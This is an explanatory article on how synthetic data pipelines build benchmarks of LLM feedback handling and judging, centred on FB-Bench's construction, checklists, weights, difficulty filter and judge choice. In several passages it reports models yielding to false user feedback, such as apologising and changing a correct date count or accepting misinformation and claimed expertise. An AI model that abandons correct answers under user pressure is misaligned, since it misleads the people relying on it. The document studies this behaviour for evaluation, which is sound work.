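# Synthetic data pipelines for building LLM feedback and judging benchmarks

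## What feedback and judging benchmarks contain, and why models write them

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs) is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and find their weaknesses. For a long time, people wrote the tasks, and people or simple programs scored the answers. Many newer benchmarks come from synthetic data pipelines, series of steps in which LLMs write most or all of the test material. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found LLM-generated material in 31.2% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

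These pipelines produce tests of two related skills. The first is responding to feedback, which means using good feedback and resisting bad feedback. The second is judging, which means telling good answers from bad ones and explaining what is wrong with the bad ones.

### Two short examples

In a feedback benchmark, a user reacts to an answer and the model under test replies. The user is right in some cases and wrong in others, and the model should change its answer only when the user is right. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a compact version from multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message suggests another wrong answer, and the model must keep its answer or switch. This repeats until the model switches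 or the wrong answers run out. They call the ability to keep a correct answer "conviction" and measure it as the share of questions on which the model has kept the right answer at every turn so far.

A companion test first omits the correct answer, so that "none of the above" is the right choice, and then offers the correct answer in the second turn. Switching to it counts as "flexibility". The two scores have to be read together, since a model that never changed an answer would lose no conviction after the first turn but would have no flexibility. Guo and colleagues also record how often the model accepts a wrong suggestion in the second turn, because a model that accepted every suggestion would score high on flexibility.

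A judging benchmark gives the model under test existing answers to evaluate. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same source document. One conversation contains a single flaw, confined to one turn. The flaw is one of seven types, such as a contradiction of an earlier statement or an invented answer to a question that the document cannot answer. The model must pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn and name the type of flaw, and it earns credit only if all three answers are right.

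The instructions to the model that writes the conversations specify which flaw to plant and where, so the correct verdict is known before the text is written and no person labels the items. The verdict is reliable only if the model follows its instructions and makes no other mistakes. Tang and colleagues therefore have a separate model, which is told the intended verdict, check every pair, and they discard the pairs that fail.

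### The parts of an item and the three roles

Neither example has all the parts that a feedback item can have, so consider an invented one. The *prompt* is a request for a notice of at most 60 words, telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine until noon. The *earlier answer* is a notice of 90 words that leaves out the times. The *feedback* is a complaint that the notice is too long and does not tell anyone when the water comes back. If a model writes this message in the role of the user, it is *simulated feedback*. There may also be a *reference response*, a notice that the builders treat as good and use to find faults in other answers or to write the grading criteria. Last comes the *checklist*, a set of yes/no questions specific to this task, each with a *weight* that fixes how much it counts:

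- Does the new notice give both the start and the end time? (0.5)
- Is it 60 words or shorter? (0.3)
- Does it still name Tuesday? (0.2)

A second attempt with the right day and times that runs to 70 words scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A short notice with the right day and no times scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Without weights, both would get the same score, two questions out of three. The general rule, given in *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for this kind of grading, is to add up the weights of the questions answered yes and divide by the sum of all the weights. The weights are an opinion about what this user cares about most, and a person or a model has to supply them.

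To test whether a model resists bad feedback, the builder starts with a correct notice and writes a false complaint about it, for instance that the end time is missing when it is there. *FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this situation "response maintenance" and uses "error correction" for the situation where the response really is wrong.

These benchmarks involve three model roles. The *generator model* writes the material, which may include prompts, references, feedback and checklists. The *candidate model* is the one under test. The *judge model* reads the candidate's answer and answers each checklist question yes or no. In a judging benchmark, the candidate is itself a judge, and grading it may not require another model. RankJudge, for example, has an answer key, so simple code can compare the candidate's verdicts with it. One model can fill two or all three roles.

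A benchmark can store feedback on a preset earlier answer and give the same feedback to every candidate. If the feedback has to respond to what the candidate has just written, a *user simulator* writes it during the test. This is a model that plays the user for one turn or a whole conversation.

### Why open-ended answers need criteria

The medical questions of Guo and colleagues need no checklist or judge, since a program can check which option the model chose. A notice to tenants is open-ended, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program that grades open-ended answers. They also regard the older measures of text overlap, BLEU and ROUGE, as ineffective here. These count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference. A good notice may share few phrases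 with the reference, while a useless one that copies the reference but changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" shares nearly all of them.

Somebody has to read the answers, and a reader without criteria gives an overall impression. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics (explicit grading criteria), distinguishes three levels of detail. Holistic grading gives one verdict on the whole answer. Analytic grading gives separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Atomic grading reduces each criterion to a single yes/no question, as in the checklist for the notice.

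Graders who score by overall impression can disagree because answers often satisfy only half of a request. Two graders can see the same faults and still give a 2 and a 4, because one minds the length more than the missing times. With yes/no questions, the person who writes the checklist decides how much each fault counts. But a vague question is still vague when the answer must be yes or no. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, a benchmark of instruction following, include an item on whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests who want to write a review, and they concede that people are unlikely to agree on what "helpful" means.

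### From model judges to model authors

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench by hand. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up (compose a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A). They tested whether models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, could grade the answers in place of people. An LLM judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. In January 2024 Qin and colleagues split the overall verdict into yes/no questions about individual requirements. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary, became eight questions. If even one review had two sentences, the answer to the question about length was no. People wrote the questions in both benchmarks, and models only graded. For FB-Bench, later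 in 2024, a model drafted feedback and checklists, and people revised them. By 2026 Tang and colleagues were able to build RankJudge without human labels on any item.

Qin and colleagues score a model by the fraction of all requirements in the benchmark that it meets, which gives long checklists more influence than short ones. If a model meets 3 out of 3 requirements on one instruction and 4 out of 8 on another, its score is 7/11, or 0.64, whereas the average of the two pass rates is 0.75. Both methods are in use, so a reader comparing two benchmarks should check which one each reports.

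Cost is the plainest reason for the move from human to model authors. For InFoBench one expert wrote each instruction with its requirements, a second expert checked them, and the work went on until the two agreed. Qin and colleagues name this manual writing as a limit on the size of the benchmark, which stopped at 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. They also priced the grading, for 50 instructions with five models' answers to each:

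| Graders | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour |

Developers write a benchmark once, but they must grade responses from every new candidate, and conversations are long. Tang and colleagues argue that chat systems produce more text than human annotators can review, so they wanted to test the model judges that take over the work.

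Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest yet seen and too close together for the test to distinguish the models. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error expected in the scores, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. This count depends heavily on the error estimate, because a larger error makes more benchmarks look saturated. Their estimate is large because it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100.

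A test that no longer separates the best models needs a harder replacement, and one written by human experts costs as much as the original did. Tang and colleagues can instead use their pipeline to regenerate their whole pool whenever a better generator or checking model appears. It is unclear whether model-written tests stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation in the fully synthetic benchmarks they sampled, but those benchmarks were young, and expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age.

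### Agreement, rank order and validity

If a judge model is to replace a person, someone has to check that the two reach the same verdicts. Suppose two graders answer the same 100 checklist questions. Each answers yes to 85, and they give the same answer on 90. Their *agreement rate*, the share of items on which both give the same verdict, is 90%.

That sounds high, but both graders answer yes most of the time and would often coincide by luck. Two graders who answered at random, each with an 85% chance of a yes, would both answer yes on 0.85² = 0.7225 of the questions and both answer no on 0.15² = 0.0225, which makes 0.745 together. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

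κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The verbal labels for these values are conventions that vary between papers. A kappa of 0.61 is "moderate" on the scale in *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that automatically attacks language models and has several judges confirm each failure, but barely "substantial" on the scale that Qin and colleagues use.

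Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. In each of these cases the graders agree on 90 questions out of 100:

| Yes answers from each grader | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

*AdversaBench* treats such a collapse in kappa as misleading, because judges may agree in substance on the hard cases even when one verdict dominates. That can happen, but in the last row each grader finds five failures and the two graders have none in common. The low kappa is a fair warning there, because the 90 shared yeses are hardly evidence that either grader can spot a fault. Strong candidates meet most of the items on an easy checklist, so lopsided verdicts are not unusual, and it seems wise to read the agreement rate and kappa together.

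People also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with people has to be compared with people's agreement with each other. A judge that matches human verdicts 80% of the time does about as well as anyone could if two people also match 80% of the time, but does poorly if they match 95% of the time. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) add in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that both kinds of agreement must be measured the same way. Researchers often score a judge against the median of several people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's, so they should also score each person against the median of the others. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, is the usual measure for graded scales and larger groups of raters.

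Benchmark users often care more about how models rank than about individual verdicts. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the same models, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two benchmarks order five models identically except that two neighbours change places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The correlation is the same wherever the swap happens, although only a swap at the top changes which model ranks first. Rank correlation is also unaffected by the level of the scores, so it is still 1 if one benchmark gives every model 20 points less than the other does.

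*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. With the tenants' notice, the phenomenon is how well a model responds when real users complain. The task is to answer one complaint, which a model may have written, and the metric is a weighted checklist, which a model may have both written and applied. The score can be wrong because the complaint is unlike anything a tenant or landlord would write, the checklist leaves out what matters, or the judge misreads the answer. High agreement between judges rules out only some of these errors. A person and a judge model can agree on all three checklist questions about the notice, with a kappa of 1, and both pass a notice that gives the wrong address, because no question covers the address.

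## FB-Bench step by step, from user log to score

To build FB-Bench, Li and colleagues started with real Chinese conversations. GPT-4o drafted most of the test material, and ten people revised the drafts. The first version, from October 2024, has 734 items. The version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 has 591 items, uses a different difficulty filter, and includes at least some new checklists.

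### From chat logs to raw dialogues

FB-Bench's raw material comes from an unnamed online chat service. Some of it is ordinary chat logs, and the rest is preference data, which consists of answers that human annotators had scored from 1 to 5. Versions of one private model wrote all the answers, and Li and colleagues exclude that model from the test.

FB-Bench sorts this material into two scenarios with simple rules. For error correction, where the earlier answer is at fault, a logged conversation must have several turns, date from the past three months, stay under 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), involve no retrieved documents and have triggered no safety restriction. Most importantly, the model's second answer must contain an apology such as "I'm sorry". This scenario also includes preference answers that scored below 3. Response maintenance, where the earlier answer is good, uses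 answers that users upvoted and preference answers that scored above 4.

Apologies are easy to detect, but they are an unreliable sign of a bad answer because models also apologise when they were right. Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how many days there are from January 1 to June 4, 2023, and the model correctly answers 155. The user then misremembers February 2023 as having 29 days, and the model apologises and changes its answer to 156. The apology rule would class this conversation as error correction, although it belongs in response maintenance. The rule also misses every conversation in which the user gave up without getting an apology. Upvotes are similarly unreliable, because people can upvote a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong.

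An in-house model then sorts the queries into eight tasks (mathematics, reasoning, coding, text extraction, text error correction, creative writing, knowledge questions and translation) and 24 subtasks. The model is over 90% accurate on an internal test. Mistakes at this step do little harm because they mostly put an item in the wrong row of the results by task, whereas a mistake about the scenario reverses what counts as a good reply.

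### What GPT-4o writes, and in what order

The logs contain real feedback, but most of it is short and repetitive, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o draft more detailed messages. (Whether model-written messages resemble those of real users is a separate question, with its own body of evidence.) For each error correction item GPT-4o works through five steps:

| Step | What GPT-4o works from | What it writes |
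|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's query | A reference response |
| 2 | The query and the earlier answer, presumably compared with the reference | The cause of the user's dissatisfaction |
| 3 | Presumably that cause, with the list of feedback types | Simulated feedback, labelled with its type |
| 4 | The query, the earlier answer and the feedback | A follow-up answer |
| 5 | Presumably all of the above | Yes/no questions with weights that sum to 1 |

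The published description states the inputs only for steps 1 and 4, and the order of the steps suggests the others.

An early mistake can spread through this chain. Suppose the query is an arithmetic puzzle, the earlier answer is wrong, and GPT-4o makes the same mistake in its reference response. In step 2, it finds nothing wrong with the result and has to find some other cause, perhaps that the explanation is too long. The simulated user asks for a shorter explanation. The follow-up answer is shorter but still wrong, and the checklist may require the wrong number, in which case a candidate loses points for correcting the error. Because all parts of the item agree with each other, a reviewer has to solve the puzzle to find the mistake.

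Response maintenance needs fewer steps. GPT-4o plays a user who gives each predefined type of feedback, then writes an unweighted checklist. Li and colleagues describe no reference response for this task, since they assume the earlier answer is good enough. If that answer is wrong, feedback meant to mislead may be right, and the benchmark will penalise any model that accepts it.

### Five deficiencies and nine kinds of feedback

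Each error correction item has a label for what is wrong with the earlier answer. Logical errors, including wrong calculations, make up 36% of these labels, failures to follow instructions 27%, factual errors 18%, and incomplete answers 13%. Another 7% are for "unprofessional" answers, which are unclear, thin or badly organised.

Six types of feedback occur in error correction and four in response maintenance. Simple questioning occurs in both, which makes nine in all. The examples below are invented and refer to the notice about the water supply:

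| Type | Scenario | Example | Share within scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out errors | Correction | "You left out the times." | 38% |
| Simple questioning | Correction | "Are you sure that's right?" | 35% |
| Clarifying intent | Correction | "I meant a notice for the lobby, not an email." | 9% |
| Detailed explanation | Correction | "Can you say more about what tenants should do?" | 8% |
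| Hinting guidance | Correction | "Think about what people need to plan their morning." | 5% |
| Raising objections | Correction | "Wouldn't a list be better than a paragraph?" | 4% |
| Simple questioning | Maintenance | "Are you sure that's right?" | 30% |
| Misinformation | Maintenance | "Nine until noon is four hours, so fix the end time." | 30% |
| Credibility support | Maintenance | "I'm a plumber, and water is never off on a Tuesday." | 25% |
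| Unreasonable requests | Maintenance | "Add that anyone who complains will be evicted." | 14% |

GPT-4o also helped draw up these categories. It analysed the faulty answers and listed root causes, which Li and colleagues grouped into the five deficiencies. They drew the feedback types for error correction from GPT-4o's summary and their own brainstorming. For response maintenance, they took simple questioning and unreasonable requests from user behaviour in the logs, and adapted the other two types from earlier research on persuasion. A kind of fault that GPT-4o tends to overlook could therefore be missing from the scheme as well as from individual items.

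### Ten people revise the drafts

The ten annotators were all Chinese and had bachelor's degrees. They received written guidance and a training session, then did a practice round that Li and colleagues reviewed. For each error correction item, one annotator judged whether the query and earlier answer were suitable, checked the labels, and then refined or rewrote the feedback and the checklist, including its weights. A second annotator reviewed the result. The annotators handled response maintenance items in much the same way, but without the weights.

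A careful annotator could catch all the mistakes described so far with this check. But the second person saw the first person's work, so there are no two independent versions to compare. Li and colleagues do not report how many drafts the annotators changed. They describe the result as "diverse human feedback" and contrast it with benchmarks whose feedback GPT-4 generated, but "model-drafted feedback that people revised" would be more accurate.

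The distinction matters because people who start from a model's suggestion tend to end up near it. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelling transcripts had an average agreement with the model of 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations of subjective material. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Models evaluated against these labels scored much higher than against labels from unaided people. The same could happen in a benchmark where one model family drafts the checklists and is also tested on it.

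However, reviewers don't always defer to a model's suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) followed students who labelled posts with a model's help. One group accepted 73% of the suggestions at first and 72% later, and another accepted 68% and then 69%, so neither group came to trust the model more over time. The groups with suggestions were also more accurate and consistent, so good suggestions can evidently improve the work.

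All three studies are about choosing labels, which is simpler than rewriting a complaint or a checklist. I would guess from them that FB-Bench's annotators caught many plain errors, such as a wrong sum, and left many of the weights close to GPT-4o's values. Nobody can look up whether a question's weight should be 0.3 or 0.4, so an annotator has little reason to change it.

### Two scoring formulas

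The judge model's instructions tell it to count a partly correct reply as a no. Error correction uses the usual weighted score, which needs no division here because the weights sum to 1:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here wⱼ is the weight of question j, and rⱼ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Response maintenance has no partial credit:

score = 1 if rⱼ = 1 for every question j, and 0 otherwise

Li and colleagues introduce this second formula by writing that "meeting any criterion in the checklist yields a score of 1", but the formula requires a yes to all of them. The contradiction appears in both the October 2024 version and the EMNLP version. It doesn't affect checklists with one question, but if a checklist has two and the reply meets only one, the score is 1 by the sentence and 0 by the formula. The formula seems the more sensible rule, since under the other a model that gave in on the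 main point could earn full marks for repeating a minor one.

Even the strict rule can give credit to a flawed reply. In one published item, four people finish a race, and the clues put D second. The earlier answer gets this right, but the user objects that D might be first. The candidate replies that its previous answer was wrong, thanks the user, works through the clues again and arrives at the same order. It scores 1 despite calling a correct answer wrong, because the only question on the checklist is about D's position.

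### The monkey and the tree

One error correction item shows how much the score depends on the weights. A monkey climbs 3 metres every minute and slides back 2, and the user asks how long it needs to climb a 20-metre tree. After 17 minutes it is at 17 metres. In the next minute it climbs 3 metres to the top and does not slide back, so the answer is 18 minutes. The earlier answer puts the monkey at 19 metres after 19 minutes and at the top in the 20th. In the feedback, the user hints at the mistake by asking whether the monkey will still slide down after it reaches the top.

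The published checklist has three questions:

- Does the answer work out that the monkey gains 1 metre per minute? (0.2)
- Does it explain that the monkey does not slide during the last 3 metres? (0.3)
- Does it arrive at 18 minutes? (0.5)

A reply that meets the first and third scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and one that gives only the correct number scores 0.5. Li and colleagues also print a real reply that wrongly concludes the monkey needs 19 minutes and 20 seconds. It scored 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the same as a bare correct answer, because the judge accepted its net gain of 1 metre and its remark that the monkey stays at the top. The faulty earlier answer already states the net gain, so a candidate that ignored the feedback and repeated that answer would still score 0.2 on the first question.

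In the first version, Li and colleagues used a different checklist for the same item. It gave 0.2 for acknowledging the feedback, for instance by apologising or thanking the user, 0.4 for the 18 minutes and 0.4 for explaining the last 3 metres. The reply with 19 minutes and 20 seconds scored 0.6 on that list, although neither the reply nor the judge model had changed. The newer checklist is probably better, since politeness no longer earns points and the right answer counts for more, but both lists had passed human revision.

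### How the difficulty filter works against its own models

An item on which every model gets full marks does not help rank the models. Li and colleagues therefore tested three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-medium and Yi-1.5-9B, on the revised items and had GPT-4o score the replies. They dropped every item on which all three got full marks, which cut the set from 846 items to 591, a 30.14% reduction.

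The three models also appear in the final ranking, and the filter puts them at a disadvantage there. Each of them had a perfect score on all 255 dropped items, so each loses only its best results. Other models may have made mistakes on some of those items, and the filter removes these mistakes from their record. Take a filter model and an outside model that both average 60 points out of 100 on the full 846 items, and suppose that the outside model averages 90 on the dropped ones:

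- Filter model: (846 × 60 − 255 × 100) / 591 = 42.7
- Outside model: (846 × 60 − 255 × 90) / 591 = 47.1

Two equally good models end up 4.3 points apart. An outside model that also scored full marks on every dropped item would gain nothing, so the distortion matters most between models of similar strength.

The published scores do not establish how much serving as a filter lowers a model's score. In the first version, Yi-1.5-9B was a filter model and scored 5.6 points lower than its variant for longer texts, which was not. The corresponding gap between two larger Yi models, neither of them a filter, was only 1.6 points, which is consistent with a penalty of a few points. However, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-medium became filter models only for the published version, and their overall scores rose by 7.9 and 6.4 points between the versions. Seven models that never served as filters, took part in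 both rounds and scored below 60 in the second gained between 5.5 and 10.7 points, so the new filter models did not visibly fall behind. Llama-3.1-8B was already last before it became a filter model, so the filter does not explain its rank.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives clearer evidence of the effect from a controlled experiment that filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. The method trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representation of the text and drops the examples that most of them get right. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and all but the weakest fell several places. The order of the other models also became unstable. On one dataset, filtering with the strongest model lowered scores from mostly 80–90% to 35–45%, where a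 few answers were enough to change a model's rank. FB-Bench's filter is much milder because it removes an item only if three different models all succeed on it. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filter models may reduce the unfairness to any one of them.

They also found that the surviving examples were those on which human annotators had disagreed most, a problem that more filter models would not solve. Some may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The same should happen in FB-Bench, because three models will rarely all get full marks on an item whose checklist requires a wrong answer. If 42 of the 846 items (5%) were faulty in this way, all 42 would probably survive and make up 7% of the final 591. The annotators revised the items before the filter was applied, and Li and colleagues mention no human check after it.

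*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, is more cautious because it puts human review after the difficulty filter. It generated 2,200 questions, tested them on four models and kept the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly. People then reviewed these by hand, since a question that every model misses may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

Other recent benchmark papers address the fairness problem directly. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a reasoning benchmark that made its tasks harder until its reference models struggled, concedes that a fair comparison between these models and others may not be possible, but expects the problem to pass once newer versions of the reference models come out. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions that end in a calculation, reran its filter with a different model, and 78.8% of the questions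 it had kept passed again. The paper concludes that the filter model only sets the level of difficulty. However, about a fifth of the questions depended on which model did the filtering, and the test does not show whether the ranking would have changed.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families used to filter its items with three models from other families. Two of the filtering families did better than the outside models, and the paper notes that both are known for strong safety training. This kind of comparison cannot separate a model's real quality from the effect of the filter. Scoring every model on the items before and after filtering would be more informative. For FB-Bench, that would mean publishing results on all 846 items.

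### Choosing the judge

To choose a judge, Li and colleagues drew 194 items at random and collected replies from five models. Human annotators graded the replies with the checklists, without knowing which model wrote each one, and four candidate judges graded them too. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o agreed with the annotators most often, at 90.91%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.47%, Qwen-Max at 89.42% and the November 2024 release of GPT-4o at 88.77%. The appendix text gives 84.79% for the August release, but the appendix table and the main text both give 90.91%, so the lower figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

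The lead over Claude is only 0.44 percentage points, or about four of the 970 replies. The 91% agreement rate is also hard to interpret because it comes without a kappa or a figure for agreement between people. It does suggest that all four models could apply these checklists about equally well.

The judges still disagreed about whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on this sample. The chosen judge gave GPT-4o 75.11 points and Claude 73.88, while the other three all put Claude ahead. One of those three was the November release of GPT-4o, so this does not look like judges simply favouring models from their own family. The sample rankings also differ from the full results. Qwen-Max came last of the five models under every judge on the sample, but it is the best of the five in the full results. Under the chosen judge, the rank correlation between the sample and the full results is −0.6,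 which is surprising for a random third of the same benchmark. The annotators saw the models only as numbers one to five, so somebody may have mixed up the names afterwards, but Li and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. A mix-up would not affect the agreement rates, but it would invalidate the comparison of GPT-4o with Claude.

GPT models thus draft items, judge replies and are themselves tested in FB-Bench. The May 2024 release of GPT-4o drafted the items, the August release judges the replies, and the May and November releases are candidates, along with GPT-4o mini. People checked the feedback, checklists and weights of every item, and they checked the judge on 194 items. They did not check the verdicts used to filter the items, or the judge's work on the other candidates. FB-Bench does not specifically describe checks of GPT-4o's reference responses, and states only in general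 terms that annotators refined everything it had drafted. No one wrote a set of checklists from scratch, which would have shown what the drafts left out.

### What the scores were

The published results cover 27 models from 2024 and early 2025, all long since surpassed. The overall score is the average of the scores for the two scenarios. DeepSeek-V3 came first with 74.86, followed by Qwen-Max with 73.22 and the November release of GPT-4o with 72.71. The May release of GPT-4o, which had drafted the items, came tenth with 66.77. Drafting the items may still have raised its score by a few points, but only experiments that change the model that drafts the items or the judge can measure such self-bias.

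Hints helped the most. The top four models scored above 80 when the feedback included a hint, though hints make up only 5% of the error correction feedback, or roughly 20 items. The same models did poorly when the user gave false information or claimed expertise. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them good at using guidance but also too ready to accept falsehoods.

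Averaging the two scenario scores can overrate a model that tends to keep its earlier answer. InternLM3-8B had the highest score in response maintenance, 81.04, but only 50.85 in error correction. A program that just repeated the earlier answer could score close to 100 in response maintenance, which would give it about 50 overall. Four of the 27 models scored lower than that overall.

The two versions of the benchmark also led to different conclusions. In October 2024, Li and colleagues reported that most models were better at correcting errors than at maintaining good answers. In the published version they call most models balanced. Several of the same dated releases took both tests:

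| Model | Correction, 2024 | Correction, 2025 | Maintenance, 2024 | Maintenance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 73.87 | 68.99 | 46.34 | 63.95 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 69.90 | 68.82 | 55.01 | 64.72 |
| Qwen-Max (September 2024) | 71.52 | 72.03 | 62.57 | 74.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.31 | 51.17 | 26.26 | 38.21 |

Claude's gap between the two scenarios shrank from 27.5 points to 5. The evaluated models had not changed, so the difference must come mainly from the benchmark. The new version changed the set of items, some checklists and two of the three filter models, and it no longer showed the judge a reference follow-up answer with the checklist. Li and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so their results can't show which of them made the models look so much steadier.

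## How other pipelines produce references, feedback, checklists and weights

For FB-Bench, GPT-4o drafted the reference, the feedback, the checklist and the weights, so a mistake in the reference could spread to the rest. Other pipelines limit this risk at different steps. Some start from an answer already known to be correct, some have experts choose the criteria, and some test each criterion on sample answers before keeping it.

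### References

Builders can make a wrong reference less likely by collecting answers from several models and keeping only the parts the models agree on, but any mistake the models share will remain.

Starting from a correct answer is safer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 problems from sources such as the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects. Most problems came with a reference answer but no marking criteria. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a checklist from each problem and its reference answer, and Lee, Kim and colleagues revised the drafts by hand.

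They then used the references to test the checklists. GPT-4.1 graded each reference answer, and they dropped the 1.1% of questions that the references failed. They take this low share as a sign of quality, but a question that a model wrote from a reference will rarely contradict it. The test also can't detect questions that require a detail from the reference that a good answer could leave out. A review by experts with doctorates partly made up for this. The experts read 854 questions from 100 problems and found 96.1% of them appropriate, but they judged the questions one at a time, so their review can't show what a checklist is missing.

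In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) consider references of limited use for open-ended requests, which may have no single correct answer. They put any fixed parts of the answer in the checklist instead. For example, one request asks for the 15th day after Christmas 2024, and a checklist question asks whether the response contains "Jan 9 2025". A small judge model can then grade the response without working out the date, but it would also apply a wrong date if the checklist contained one.

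### Feedback

In RefineBench, the checklist also supplies the feedback. The candidate answers the problem, and GPT-4.1 answers each checklist question yes or no. In *guided refinement*, the next message tells the candidate which criteria it failed to meet, and the candidate tries again. In *self-refinement*, the candidate gets no such information and must decide for itself what to change and when to stop. Both run for up to five turns, counting the first answer. The score is the percentage of problems on which the answer meets every criterion:

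| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The first answers score low partly because an answer must meet every criterion on its checklist, and a checklist has 9.9 criteria on average. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

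Lee and colleagues conclude that many models can correct faults but cannot find them. The gap between the last two columns overstates this, because the feedback comes from the same checklist as the score. If a criterion is that the answer must be 18 minutes, a candidate that receives it as feedback learns the solution. Lee and colleagues also showed two models the complete checklist during self-refinement, which gives an idea of how much the criteria alone contribute. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 instead of 31.3, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2 instead of 4.6. Seeing the checklist thus gave Gemini 70% of the gain it got from guided feedback, and Llama 67%. Few real users could provide the whole checklist, so the guided scores are best read as an upper limit.

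They also tried giving feedback on only half of the criteria, which is closer to real use because people seldom list everything that is wrong. The models fixed most of the faults mentioned in the feedback but still struggled with the rest.

RefineBench also has no false complaints like those in FB-Bench's response maintenance items. Unless GPT-4.1 makes a mistake as the judge, all the feedback is correct according to the checklist, so a candidate is not penalized for accepting all of it. A high guided score is therefore not evidence that a model can resist bad feedback.

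*Prometheus* (2023), an early project on training judge models, used "feedback" to mean a written assessment followed by a score. The researchers trained two Llama 2 models to write such feedback, using data produced by GPT-4 and called the Feedback Collection. To get answers of different quality, they told GPT-4 to write each one to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. They built a test set, Feedback Bench, by the same procedure, with some answers graded by criteria the models had seen in training and others by new criteria. In both cases GPT-4 determined what an answer worth 3 points looks like, so the test mainly measures how well a judge has learned GPT-4's standards.

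*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from complaints by real users instead. GPT-4o searched 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. It then summarised what each user wanted, such as shorter and more direct answers, and the summary became the checklist. GPT-4o's labels agreed moderately well with human annotators' labels, with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

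GPT-4o used the same summary to write a better answer. When it later compared this answer with a worse one, it preferred the better one in more than 70% of cases if it used the summary as a checklist, but often chose the worse one without it. The result with the checklist is weak evidence that the new answers would please the users, because the same summary guided the answers and served as the checklist for judging them. If GPT-4o misunderstood a complaint, the new answer would reflect that mistake and still do well against the checklist.

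### Checklists

The simplest method is TICK, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues published in 2024. A model turns the instruction into yes/no questions in a single step, and the score is the share of yes answers. For the tenants' notice, it would probably ask about the length, the day and the times, because the request mentions them, but it would be more likely to miss a requirement that the request doesn't state.

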